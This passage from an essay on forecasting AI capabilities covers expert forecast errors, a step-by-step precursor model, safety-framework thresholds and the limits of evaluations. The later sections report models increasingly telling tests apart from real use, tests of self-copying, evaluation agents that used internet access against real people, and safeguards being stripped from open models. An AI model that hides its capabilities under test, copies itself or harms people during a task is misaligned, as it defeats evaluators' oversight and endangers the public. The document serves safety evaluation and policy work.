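The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

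Todd attributes that error to expecting a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which are hard but have known answers, and having new ideas. AI had reached 94% on the benchmark by September 2026, the month OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. A forecaster can correctly identify an earlier skill and still badly misjudge how soon the next one will follow.

Todd had also forecast a pace about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Scores on most benchmarks rise together, so someone who misjudges the general pace will be wrong about most of them in the same direction. The forecasts in Todd's review are therefore closer to a few tests of forecasting skill than to dozens of independent ones.

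Not everything came earlier than forecasters expected. Most correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by 2026. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid advances. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%. Todd puts overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

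None of these forecasts came from an urn model, so their errors are not evidence for or against it. But the errors show that a forecast can be badly wrong over 18 months, which is shorter than the two-year average in the four-step example.

### How far experts disagree about the pace

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was hard to predict whether AI capabilities would keep improving at their recent pace. They considered it plausible that, up to 2030, progress could slow or stop (for example, because of shortages of data or energy), continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically (for example, if AI began to speed up AI research). AI now appears to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

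The four-step example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose each step takes an average of six months at the current pace, twelve months if progress slows, and three if it accelerates.

| Pace | Average time per step | Chance of arrival within a year, with no steps completed | Chance of arrival within a year, with three steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 12 months | 2% | 63% |
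| Current | 6 months | 14% | 86% |
| Faster | 3 months | 57% | 98% |

Two experts who agree on every step leading to a capability but disagree about the pace could at first give it chances of 2% and 57%. Once three steps are complete, both would say it will probably arrive within a year. Evidence about component skills can therefore help a government even if experts never agree about the general rate of progress.

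In what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Officials could ease this dilemma by agreeing in advance which component skills should trigger which preparations. They then wouldn't have to act on a speculative date or wait for the whole capability to appear.

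### What safety frameworks could do

A safety framework is an AI company's plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks often set capability thresholds and the safeguards the company will introduce when a model reaches them.

The calculations above suggest that frameworks should set earlier thresholds for component skills. AISI already tracks precursors, which it describes as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities, separately from tests of dangerous activities such as a model copying itself to other computers. A company could start work on safeguards when a model passes a precursor test and put them into effect before a model passes the test of the whole capability.

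Evaluators should also test more often once most of the components are in place. In the four-step example, suppose the third step is completed at a random point between two tests six months apart. There is a 37% chance that the fourth step will also be completed before the next test, in which case the evaluator would discover the dangerous capability without having seen the last warning sign. Testing every three months lowers that chance to 21%, and testing every month lowers it to 8%. A company with a limited budget could test less often in the earlier stages.

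Evaluators need to test later versions of a model as well as new releases. After AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint of the same model. That checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten before. The rise could easily be luck, since two batches of ten attempts by equally good models will often differ that much. But the newer checkpoint also became the first model to complete AISI's second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

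Testing a model only a few times can also miss a capability altogether. A model that succeeds once in every 20 attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who can try hundreds of times would still find the model useful.

Companies also need plans for crossing several thresholds at once. If the safeguards for each dangerous capability rely on the same few engineers, a company that could handle any one capability might be unable to handle three together. In the example with five capabilities, three or more arrivals in one year were about 12 times as likely with a shared prerequisite as they were when the capabilities arrived independently. A company could estimate how many people and how much computing power its safeguards would need if one release crossed several thresholds, and decide beforehand to delay the release if it doesn't have enough of either.

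### Short warnings, wrong components and late tests

All of this assumes that the steps are far enough apart for a warning to be useful. If the four steps instead take 12.8, 6.4, 3.2 and 1.6 months on average, the total is still two years, but the third step gives only about 1.6 months' warning of the fourth. This could happen if AI research accelerates. Within a single training run, the warning may be even shorter. In Howe's experiments on small models, the precursor of induction appeared about 15% of a training run before induction itself, which would be about two weeks in a three-month run.

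Evaluators may also be watching the wrong components. Howe's simple precursor signal raised a false alarm in all ten runs on one artificial language in which induction could not form. Repeated false alarms would be expensive, and a company might begin to ignore them. Evaluators could also miss a capability because it develops in a different way, much as a model with its copying ability suppressed still learned tasks from examples.

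Zero Energy may be an example of an overlooked component. Constantin reports that the OpenAI models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen models do in its ranges. If success required these skills, tests of the known components would not have fully shown how close the models were to solving the exercise. AISI also acknowledges that its narrow tasks cover only some of the skills that real cyberattacks require.

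Even well-chosen tests can come too late. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the beginning of October. AI companies did not have to stop developing models or offering them to customers during the pause. If dangerous capabilities make testing risky, it may slow down just when it needs to be more frequent.

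Models may also show less capability in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Tests also limit how many tokens a model can use. AISI's range experiments used up to 100 million per attempt, and AISI expected performance to improve with more. Users who allow more tokens, or who build better software around the model, may therefore find capabilities that the tests missed.

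Safeguards on one company's model also protect people only until a similar model is available without them. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model, and users can modify it to remove its safeguards. If the same gap applies to a dangerous capability, defenders will have four to seven months to prepare after it first appears in a closed model, plus any warning they got from seeing its component skills appear earlier.
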